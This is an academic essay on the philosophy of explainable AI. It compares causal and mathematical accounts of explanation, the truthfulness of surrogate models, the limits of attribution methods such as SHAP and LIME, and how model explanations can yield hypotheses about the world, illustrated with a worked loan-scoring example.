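Karimi (2026), in the March position paper *Position*, describes explainable AI as "causality in disguise". Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the true causal model of the relevant system, which is what would make an explanation correct. Such a model consists of structural equations and the probabilities of whatever the equations leave unexplained. In a neural network, the equations determine the values of the layers and outputs, while the input comes from outside.

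Karimi lists six questions about the data, the model's workings and its individual decisions, and proves two theorems about them. The first is that, under standard assumptions, anyone with the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely. The second is that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one will get at least one answer wrong.

The theorems prove less than they seem to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so, unsurprisingly, having that model is enough. The second theorem also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is nearly its conclusion. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and presents the true model as an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics. That ideal may be useful, but it doesn't show that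 a network's layers are causes. Karimi assumes this by treating them as variables in a causal model. The opposing view Karimi discusses is about whether such models capture how people think, not whether networks have causes.

The theorems also cover more than our applicant needs to know. They concern the process that generated the data, which for the lender includes whatever leads people to repay or default. The applicant needs only the lender's formula to find out whether an income of 40 would have been enough, even if the formula predicts repayment incorrectly.

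### What would differ in practice

For most questions about outputs, it doesn't matter which side is right. Both would change the income to 40, run the program and report an approval. They also recommend some of the same research. Karimi regards mechanistic interpretability as a successful search for causes, and wants researchers to group a network's billions of small parts into variables that people can understand, as Geiger and colleagues do. Buijsman regards Geiger and colleagues' structural equations as describing non-causal dependence, but swapping internal values gives the same result on either reading.

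The two views differ in what they can explain when a computer malfunctions. In binary code, a single wrong digit can turn a stored 10 into 26. If that happened to our applicant's score, the lender would approve the loan. The formula can't explain this approval, because it gives a score of 10. Only a causal explanation that mentions the faulty memory can. Buijsman accepts that a computer's answers are sure to match the abstract model's only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly.

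A large network can also give slightly different outputs on two machines when neither is broken, because computers round numbers and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. For an applicant right at the threshold, one server might approve the loan and another refuse it. If the specification has no rule for how to round, both servers have followed it, and an engineer who wants to explain the difference has to look at the machines.

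The mathematical view has an advantage when a problem has no cause that anyone could remove. A team that assumes every failure comes from the data or the training might spend months trying to meet all three fairness conditions, even though the theorem shows that they have to choose among the conditions. Mathematics can also cover untested cases. The loan formula implies that nobody with an income below 20 will ever get a loan from this lender, which no number of test applications could prove.

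Neither view of the model is enough for someone who has to decide what to do next. Suppose our applicant learns that an income of 40 would be enough and takes a second job that pays 10, but has to borrow 5 for a car to get there. The new score is 40 − 2 × 15 = 10, the same as before. Karimi is right that good advice here requires causal knowledge, but the relevant causes are in the applicant's life, and Buijsman never denied that those exist.

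## Whether an explanation must be true of the model

People usually explain a complex model with a simpler approximation, which gets some of the complex model's outputs wrong. Most accounts of scientific explanation don't allow this. Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true, and Woodward requires them to be at least approximately true. Philosophers call this requirement *factivity*. The usual reason for it, given in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019), is that without it we would have to accept that the discredited phlogiston theory explained why things burn.

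The philosopher Duncan Pritchard offers a more everyday case. If I believe that vandals burned down my house when faulty wiring did it, I don't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the case of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Much of the dispute about surrogates is over whether they are more like the vandal story or Newtonian physics.

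### Why a surrogate must be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that "explanations must be wrong". Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate, simpler model that imitates a black box. If this model matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead, so if they still need the black box, the two must sometimes differ. If they agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

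Rudin proposes using models that people can follow in the first place, at least for high-stakes decisions. American courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules, based mainly on age and past offences, is just as accurate.

The argument works against surrogates for a whole model, but an explanation of one output can be exactly true without replacing the model. "The lender refuses everyone with an income below 20" is true of the loan model and doesn't reveal the formula. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tests rules of this kind on three credit datasets. Whenever a test case matched a rule, the model gave the output the rule predicted. LIME explanations used in the same way had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71%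 and 3.33%. The models in this study were simple enough to contain exact rules, but a deep network may have no rule that is short, exact and broad enough to be useful.

### A straight line in place of a curve

Suppose a model squares its input, and someone explains its output at x = 1 with the straight line 2x − 1. The line has the same value and slope as the model's curve at that point.

| x | Model: x² | Surrogate: 2x − 1 | Error |
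| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The error is (x − 1)², so anyone who can accept an error of 0.01 can use the line for x between 0.9 and 1.1. Someone who needs a wider range could choose a different line. Between 0 and 2, the line 2x − 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, whereas the first line is off by 1 at both ends. But the new line is off by 0.5 at x = 1, the input whose output needed explaining.

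Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how large a domain it covers and how accurate it is there. They think approximations like LIME's work as scientific models do, and differ from the everyday explanations people give each other. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering, but GPS would be too inaccurate if its designers ignored general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's laws safely because they know where those laws fail. A loan applicant who receives a surrogate usually doesn't know where it fails, and may be misled. Someone who had only the line 2x − 1 would expect the output to fall by 4 if x went from 1 to −1, when it would stay the same.

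For people affected by decisions, Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore prefer counterfactual explanations, which they had proposed in 2017. A program can compute a counterfactual exactly, so there is no approximation error. But each counterfactual covers only one other case. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a surrogate offers more to people who know its limits, because those people can use it to answer their own what-if questions.

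Stating a surrogate's limits also helps meet the factivity requirement. It is false that the output is 2x − 1, but true that the output is within 0.01 of 2x − 1 when x is between 0.9 and 1.1. A surrogate stated with its domain and margin of error is a true claim about the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that XAI researchers seldom test their approximations properly or say where they hold. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still warns that a simple surrogate may misrepresent a strongly nonlinear model, and that users must always check how well it fits.

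### Surrogates as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalisation objection. Critics say that a surrogate only rationalises an output, much as people sometimes invent a plausible reason for what they have already done. Fleisher puts the objection like this:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
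2. Its outputs sometimes differ from those of the black box.
3. If both of these things are true, the surrogate probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because much successful science would fail the same test. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry companions, biologists use a model in which two bats at a time play a repeated game. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-term advantage of sharing food.

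Fleisher thinks that idealisations like these, including LIME's, help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp, show what doesn't matter by setting it to zero, and let people focus on one pattern among many, which for LIME is the effect of small changes to the input. In one well-known case, LIME's linear model was false, but it led people to the true belief that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

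The comparison with physics is weakest on flagging. Physicists know that gas molecules interact, and that they can ignore this at low pressure and high temperature because adding the missing terms hardly changes the result. Someone reading a LIME explanation has no such knowledge. For the model that squares its input, the best-fitting line very close to x = 0 is flat. A surrogate fitted there would give x a weight of zero, although x is the only thing that affects the output.

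Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree and that successful uses of them may be rare at the moment. He argues only that such uses are possible in principle. His defence allows a surrogate to be false, but he thinks that if a lender justifies a refusal by saying that the applicant's income was too low, income should actually have driven the decision.

### Telling an idealisation from a deception

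Some idealisations do harm. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computing time, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The model therefore overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what distinguishes this case from the ideal gas law, since both involve falsehoods.

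Sullivan answers that researchers should check an explanation in stages. They should ask what it is for, what kind of idealisation it uses and what justifies that kind, which values it should serve, how to test whether it serves them, and what users will take from it. An explanation can fail at any stage, or because the stages don't fit together.

For the testing stage, Sullivan borrows Strevens's view that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. Writing b for the black box and e for the surrogate, Sullivan considers three possible rules:

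- *Map*: e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that e treats as irrelevant leaves the output of b unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

The crude surrogate "approve if income is at least 40" fails the map rule, because the lender would approve someone with an income of 30 and no debt. Whether it passes the elimination rule for our applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, depends on how we remove the debt. Setting the debt to zero raises the score to 30, so the lender approves the loan and the surrogate fails. Replacing the debt with an average of 10 changes nothing, so the surrogate passes. The elimination rule therefore needs a baseline, as SHAP does.

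The map rule seems too strict. No real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly, so the law would fail an equally strict test. By Rudin's argument, any surrogate that met the rule could also replace the black box. The prob rule is less strict, but Sullivan points out that users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. An engineer looking for bugs might be satisfied with probabilities.

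Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all at risk of failing. Counterfactuals are exact, but someone has to select them, and a selection that serves one purpose can undermine another. Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman a loan mainly because of her sex, though paying off a debt would be just enough to change the decision. Telling her to pay off the debt is useful advice, but as an explanation it hides the main reason. Sullivan thinks giving the advice is legitimate only if the lender makes clear that it is advice.

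One remedy is to use several methods together. Chemists do the same with two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. Combining methods may also make deception harder. In one study, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME. But someone has to decide how to weigh conflicting results, and several explanations at once can overwhelm people. Sullivan suspects this remedy suits engineers auditing a model better than it suits the public.

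### Judging a tool by what people can do with it

Páez argues that opaque models have no explanations in the philosophers' sense, and proposes dropping the word "explanation" and asking whether people understand the system. On this view, understanding is a skill that other people can test. Someone who understands a system can use it successfully, which might mean predicting what it will do, repairing it or even gaming it.

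Páez draws on two accounts of understanding. Henk de Regt describes a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no idea how. The student knows the cause but doesn't understand the warming, because understanding requires the ability to use what one knows. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that understanding something means being able to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different.

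These philosophers disagree about factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski keep it, and would presumably count wrong answers to what-if questions as a lack of understanding. De Regt and Páez give it up. Páez thinks a surrogate only needs to be "true enough", a phrase from Catherine Elgin, and that how true is enough depends on the user and the purpose. A subway map, for example, gets the distances and tunnel routes wrong, but it has to include the right stations and connections. Páez therefore takes the resemblance between surrogates and scientific models as a reason to use surrogates, while Mittelstadt and colleagues take it as a reason to look for something else.

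The two sides may disagree less in practice than they seem to, because both can accept a false picture that leads to correct answers. For example, passengers who use a subway map successfully form true beliefs about where to change trains, and they don't rely on the map for distances. Páez objects that many what-if claims are impossible to verify. That objection is fair for claims about the climate but weak for claims about a model, because anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again.

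One of Páez's examples also supports Rudin's rival view that people should use interpretable models in place of black boxes and their surrogates. The example, which Rudin helped create, is a short list of if-then rules for assessing the risk of a stroke. It did about as well as some much more complex methods and was simple enough for doctors to use, and it predicts strokes directly instead of imitating a black box.

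### Whether success can hide a false belief

Suppose all the lender's applicants have a debt of 10, but those from the north side of town have an income of 50 and those from the south side have an income of 30. The northerners score 30 and get their loans, while the southerners score 10 and don't. A loan officer who believes that the model refuses people because they live on the south side will predict every decision correctly. The belief is false because the model doesn't use addresses, and a southerner who moved north with the same income and debt would still be refused.

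Rudin describes a dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores that COMPAS gave defendants. This model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If the scores follow a curve with age, a straight line fits them imperfectly, and race can appear to account for some of the error because it is correlated with age. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

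So a false belief about a model can yield correct predictions, but only until someone asks a question that exposes it. The loan officer would predict wrongly if someone changed an applicant's address but not their income. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard for understanding includes such questions, so the officer doesn't meet it. A test that used only past applicants would miss the problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a stricter test, counterfactual simulation, to language models' explanations of their own answers. An explanation counts as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answer to an altered question.

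A surrogate can also agree closely with a model and still miss something important about it. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but missed what made it more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the real data less well than a linear model trained directly on that data. Such a surrogate might explain most of the network's outputs reasonably well, but it would not help someone who asks why the network does better than a simple formula.

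A user's confidence in an explanation is even weaker evidence of its truth than success is. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people trust explanations too readily, which makes them vulnerable to deceptive ones that follow the field's advice on good explanations. They demonstrate this in a user study. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can result from a method's limitations or people's biases.

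### What agreement between methods can show

There is often no known correct explanation of a deep network's output to compare with the one a tool gives. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two kinds of consistency as necessary conditions for trusting an explanation. The first, *explanatory robustness*, requires that different methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same output, and that they not give matching explanations of very different outputs.

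The second is *explanation method robustness*, which each method has to meet by itself. Let z₁ and z₂ be two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and let E(z) be the explanation that the method gives for z. With suitable measures of distance, d′ for cases and d for explanations, the conditions are:

> if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) < δ
>
> if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) > δ′

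Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. How similar or different they must be depends on the context. Popular methods have failed each of these conditions in published tests.

The second condition can rule out a correct explanation. The loan model has the same slopes for every applicant, so a method that reports them gives very different applicants the same explanation. Schuster and Boge allow for this with a weaker version, which requires different cases to get different explanations only most of the time. But a method that reports a linear model's slopes fails this version too, because it gives every case the same explanation.

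Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Slopes and SHAP rank our applicant's inputs differently, but each correctly measures a different quantity, so Schuster and Boge compare only methods with the same goal.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model has five features, and one of them matters most. Two methods each name the right feature with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right feature with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and on a wrong one with probability 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04, so they are right 90% of the time when they agree. But if the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first, they always agree and are still right only 60% of the time.

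Many XAI tools share assumptions. LIME and saliency maps, for example, both describe how a model responds to changes near one input, so both can miss what happens further away. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. They cite studies showing that inconsistent methods are untrustworthy, and leave it to future experiments to find out how often consistent ones are right. Those experiments would need models for which researchers already know the correct explanation.

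### When a false surrogate is true enough

The surrogate "approve if income is at least 40" is exactly right for people with a debt of 10 who want to know how much income they need. It is wrong for the same people if they ask whether paying off some debt would help, because it implies that debt makes no difference. For debts between 8 and 12, the real cut-off is between 36 and 44. An error of up to 4 may be acceptable to someone making rough plans, but not to someone about to apply with an income of 40 and a debt of 12.

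*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this dependence on the question explicit. It treats an explanation as a surrogate built to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a model, and measures the error in the surrogate's answers. Two incompatible surrogates can do equally well on the same questions, so a good result supports using a surrogate for those questions but doesn't show that it is the only correct description of the model.

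To find out whether a surrogate is true enough, someone first has to settle the question it should answer, the range of inputs and the largest acceptable error, and then compare the surrogate with the real model on many inputs from that range. If 300 randomly chosen inputs produce no unacceptable errors, we can be about 95% confident that the surrogate fails on no more than 1% of the range. The inputs should include unusual combinations, such as northerners with low incomes, since a sample of past applicants would preserve the correlations that misled the loan officer. It also helps to vary the features that the surrogate leaves out and to test more heavily around the case that someone has asked about, because a surrogate that fails on only 1% of the range can still mislead if the failures are all near that case.

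Anyone who can run a model can find out what it would do. Checking an answer to "Which feature mattered most?" is harder, because people first have to agree on what "mattered" means. They can then test an explanation tool on models built so that the answer is known, but success there is only indirect evidence that the tool is right about a much larger network.

Finally, researchers should test whether users know the surrogate's limits. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included any study of users. A user study should include some cases outside the surrogate's range, where the best answer is "I don't know". A test that rewards only correct predictions would encourage people to guess.

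## What attribution scores can tell about the model and about the world

SHAP gave our loan applicant a score of −20 for income because the applicant earned 30 and the average past applicant earned 50. That score is correct by SHAP's definition, but people who read it usually have other questions. The applicant may want to know what the model would do if they earned more, which is a question about the model. An economist may want to know whether people with low incomes are less likely to repay, which is a question about borrowers. The score doesn't answer either question, for different reasons.

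### The same score from opposite models

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the baseline is a single person who earns 50. SHAP's score for income is then the output for the applicant minus the output for that person. Here are three models the lender might have, with outputs that follow straight lines between the incomes listed:

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
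| 25 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| 30 (the applicant) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| 50 (the baseline) | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| SHAP score for income | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Income gets the same score in Models 1 and 2, but earning 5 more would raise the applicant's output by 5 in Model 1 and lower it by 5 in Model 2. In Model 3, income gets a score of zero, even though the output depends on incomes around 30 exactly as it does in Model 1. So an applicant who sees only the score can't tell whether earning a little more would help, hurt or do nothing.

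Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that every attribution method with two popular properties has this problem:

- A method is *complete* if the scores for an output add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output over the baseline.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get in a model that contained only its own function.

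SHAP has both properties. Its scores for our applicant's income and debt add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average one, and income would also score −20 in a model that used income alone. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, also has both. It averages the output's derivative with respect to a feature along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

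The proof generalises the result in the table. A complete score depends on the model's output at the baseline, which can be far from the applicant. We can therefore keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and give the score any value by changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

This requires two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range that the question is about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include the bent functions. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption, but linear models don't. Anyone who knows that the loan model is linear can divide income's score of −20 by the applicant's distance from the average, also −20, and recover the weight of 1. (Even this fails for a feature on which the applicant is exactly average, because both numbers are then zero.)

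Bilodeau and colleagues compare the use of such scores to guessing. Suppose an analyst wants to flag models in which extra income lowers the output, and sees only the score. The analyst's *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of flagging any model that has this flaw, and the *specificity* is the lowest probability of passing any model that doesn't. A rule that flags Model 2 nine times out of ten must flag Model 1 just as often, because their scores are the same, so it passes Model 1 only one time in ten. In general,

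> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An analyst who ignored the scores and flagged models at random could do as well.

This worst-case result covers every model the lender could have, including strange ones that training might never produce. It shows that the scores come with no guarantee, though they may still be useful for some models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied typical performance. For a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

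They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they checked whether the scores showed which way to move a feature to raise the output, and which features the output was most sensitive to. They found the right answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, plain derivatives and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing, but this may matter less than it seems, because the tests were about single pixels and people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

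These mistakes can affect real decisions. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure, but Model 3 shows why that doesn't follow.

### Asking the model directly

Unlike SHAP, the derivative of a model's output with respect to a feature reliably shows whether the output will respond to a small enough change in that feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on many changed inputs.

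Suppose an engineer wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output does move that much at some value of the feature, it must also respond at nearby values, so testing randomly chosen values will eventually detect a response. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each run has a 40% chance of detecting one, and five runs have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). A model that ignores the feature never responds, so the test gives no false alarms.

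The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. If the engineer has to vary ten features together, the chance per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a credit model but could take a lot of compute for a very large network. More efficient search methods exist, but nobody has proved for which questions they are reliable.

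### When methods or models disagree

Attribution methods often give different results for the same output, sometimes only because they measure different things, as slopes and SHAP scores do. Counting how often the results differ would therefore mix these cases with real errors.

Disagreement between attribution methods can do harm even when no method is wrong, because a company that has to justify a decision can pick the method whose result suits it. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Bordt and colleagues on this risk.

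Explanations can also agree when they should differ. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Some kinds of saliency map looked much the same afterwards, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned.

Rankings of features by importance can differ between models as well as between methods. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, the rankings were unstable when they retrained the model with a different random seed. They think the true share is probably higher, because their survey would have missed many cases. These rankings describe each model as a whole, so the figure doesn't show how often two methods give conflicting results for one applicant.

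The instability comes from correlated features. Suppose the lender's records contain this year's income and last year's, and the two are equal for every past borrower. A model that uses only this year's income fits the records as well as one that uses only last year's, and the random seed may determine which model the lender gets. SHAP will give all the credit to this year's income in one model and to last year's in the other.

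Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that reflects the model must change when one model replaces the other. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more models and reporting ties where the order is unstable.

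This advice doesn't help our applicant. The lender used one model, and if that model relied on last year's income, the explanation should include it, even if a model trained with another seed would not have relied on it. An average over 25 models mostly describes models the lender never used. The advice makes more sense for the economist who wants to learn about borrowers, since the seed doesn't affect whether people repay their loans.

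### A feature that only cancels noise

Even a perfectly stable score can mislead about the world. Suppose a model must predict a target y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from two features. Feature A is y + e, where e is noise, and feature B is e alone. The noise is equally likely to be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, whatever y is. A model that computes A − B is always right, because (y + e) − e = y.

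When y is 1 and e is 3, A is 4 and B is 3. Both features average zero, so the version of SHAP that ignores correlations gives A a score of +4 and B a score of −3, which add up to the output of 1. B has a large score, but someone who knew only B could guess y no better than chance.

Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. Cooks use one when they weigh flour in a bowl and subtract the weight of the empty bowl. The bowl's weight doesn't indicate how much flour there is, but the cook needs it to work out the flour's weight.

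Haufe and colleagues argue from examples like this that attribution scores can't serve several of the purposes people use them for. In one of their cases, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a good model may use age to correct for this. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly dismiss the model, or wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease.

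According to Haufe and colleagues, the methods that give scores to suppressors include derivatives, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. A model that people can read doesn't solve the problem, since even one as simple as A − B gives the suppressor B a weight of −1.

The version of SHAP that takes correlations into account may not help. If A is 4, then either y is 1 and e is 3, or y is −1 and e is 5, and these are equally likely. We therefore can't infer anything about y from A alone or from B alone, but the two together determine it. Whichever feature we learn second raises the expected output from 0 to 1, so this version gives each of them +0.5.

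A common test of attribution methods doesn't detect this problem either. Researchers remove the features with high scores and count the method as faithful if the model's accuracy falls. In our case, removing B lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 7 out of 12, or about 58%, so a method that gives B a high score passes the test.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define what a correct explanation is before designing methods to produce one, and then test the methods on artificial data for which they know the right answer. As a minimal requirement, they suggest that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which B is not.

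### Whether the model uses the noise

A defender of these methods can reply that the model does depend on B. If a faulty sensor records B as 5 instead of 3, the output changes from 4 − 3 = 1 to 4 − 5 = −1, which is wrong. To find out why, an engineer needs to know that the model subtracts B, and would not learn this from a method that gave B a score of zero.

Haufe and colleagues object that changing B alone creates data that could not occur, since the noise affects both features. If e really rose from 3 to 5, A would rise from 4 to 6 and the output would still be 1. This is a good objection if we are asking what happens when the noise changes, but not if we are asking what happens when someone records it wrongly. Using a heavier bowl doesn't change the cook's answer, but writing down the wrong weight for the bowl does. Engineers often ask for an explanation because they suspect a mistake,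 so it would be odd to rule out mistakes in the data.

So the score of −3 can help explain why the model's output was 1, but it is no reason to think the noise had anything to do with y being 1. In Räz's terms, the first explanandum is ŷ and the second belongs to S.

The distinction is harder to apply to discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score for race may mean only that the model is removing variation related to race from other features. But if B were race, two people with the same A and different B would still get different outputs. A regulator can learn of this from a score, but would have to find out what the correction does before deciding whether it is acceptable.

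### Turning scores into hypotheses

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) accept that explaining a model is different from explaining a phenomenon, but think that attribution scores can help with both. A model that predicts well may have picked up a pattern that scientists haven't noticed. Attribution scores can suggest what the pattern is, and scientists can combine this with what they already know to form a hypothesis about the world. They then have to test the hypothesis on evidence that wasn't used to train or test the model.

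For a test to be worthwhile, the hypothesis and its rivals must predict different results. Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power that Schupbach and Sprenger developed. For a hypothesis H and new evidence E, it is

> [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1. Suppose H and its only rival are equally likely at first, and E has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if the rival is true. The probability of H then rises to 0.8 if E occurs and falls to 0.2 if it doesn't. The explanatory power of H is 0.6, and that of the rival is −0.6. If both hypotheses made E equally likely, both would score zero, and checking whether E occurred would not help decide between them.

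Boge and Mosig's best example comes from pharmacology. A compound that acts on two proteins can sometimes be a better drug than one that acts on a single protein, so researchers would like to know which parts of a molecule make this possible. Feldmann and Bajorath first trained classifiers to distinguish dual-target compounds from single-target ones for particular pairs of proteins. A classifier trained on one pair usually did no better than chance on another, so there seemed to be no structure that all dual-target compounds share. Together with Philipps, they then looked for structures that matter for particular pairs:

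1. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to recognise the dual-target compounds.
2. They used Shapley values to find the features that contributed most to each compound's classification as dual-target. Each feature recorded whether certain atoms and bonds were present.
3. They ranked the features that came up most often and marked them on diagrams of the molecules.

In two dual-target compounds, the marked atoms formed caffeine. A few single-target compounds also contained caffeine, and the classifier got almost all of them wrong, which suggests it was using caffeine to recognise dual-target compounds.

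At this point, Feldmann and colleagues had explained only their classifier. The hypothesis about the world is that the caffeine part of certain compounds causes them to act on both monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. The researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study by Pretorius and colleagues in which a different group of compounds containing caffeine also acted on both proteins, so the pattern was not limited to the first sample.

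Boge and Mosig say that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left, which seems too strong. The 2008 results already existed, and people who search for supporting studies can overlook conflicting ones. The single-target compounds that contain caffeine also show that caffeine isn't enough by itself. Boge and Mosig suggest better tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether the molecule still acts on both proteins, or comparing large, varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine.

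Tests like these would also reveal a suppressor. If a scientist saw the score of −3 and suspected that B affects y, they could measure both in new cases and would find no connection.

A test can succeed without explaining a phenomenon. In another of Boge and Mosig's cases, a network highlighted parts of tissue images that seemed to be tumours. The researchers checked this by staining the tissue. The staining supported the view that the network had learned to find tumours, but nobody learned anything new about how tumours develop.

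### Evidence that connects a model to its target

In 2022, Sullivan argued that *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity, limits how much scientists can understand with a machine-learning model. Link uncertainty is greater when scientists have less or weaker evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of how cities become segregated. People can learn from it without knowing how it was programmed, as long as they have evidence about how residents choose where to live.

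The suppressor case supports part of this. The model A − B is completely transparent, but nobody can tell from the formula whether B is related to y. Finding out requires data on A, B and y.

Evidence that links a model to real phenomena may not be enough for the model to explain them, though. Boge and Mosig give the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, so plenty of evidence links it to real proteins, but its predictions don't explain how proteins fold. Räz and Beisbart make a similar reply to Sullivan. They agree that scientists can understand a subject better by using a model they don't understand, but not that doing so is enough to understand *why* something happens.

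Another way to learn about the world from a model is to extract a causal graph from it. Geiger and colleagues' method can find simple equations that describe what a network does. Wu and colleagues used it to describe how the language model Alpaca handled a task about prices, and their equations matched its behaviour in 85% of tests. If a network predicts a natural phenomenon, scientists could try reading such equations as a description of what causes what in nature.

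Buijsman argues that these graphs can only be candidate explanations, because a network can predict well without getting the causes right. One model of pneumonia deaths predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. In the hospital records, the patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, where better treatment kept more of them alive. An accurate graph of this model would show asthma reducing the risk of death, and a hospital that trusted the graph might send home the patients who most need care.

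Haufe and colleagues' minimal requirement wouldn't prevent this mistake because asthma, unlike B, was statistically associated with the outcome. The association didn't mean that asthma protects people.

Adding the level of treatment to the model's inputs might help, but a purely predictive model still doesn't represent how its inputs affect one another. Other models make predictions that violate physical laws. Buijsman cites a climate model that violated the conservation of energy, especially in conditions unlike its training data. A graph extracted from that model would violate it too.

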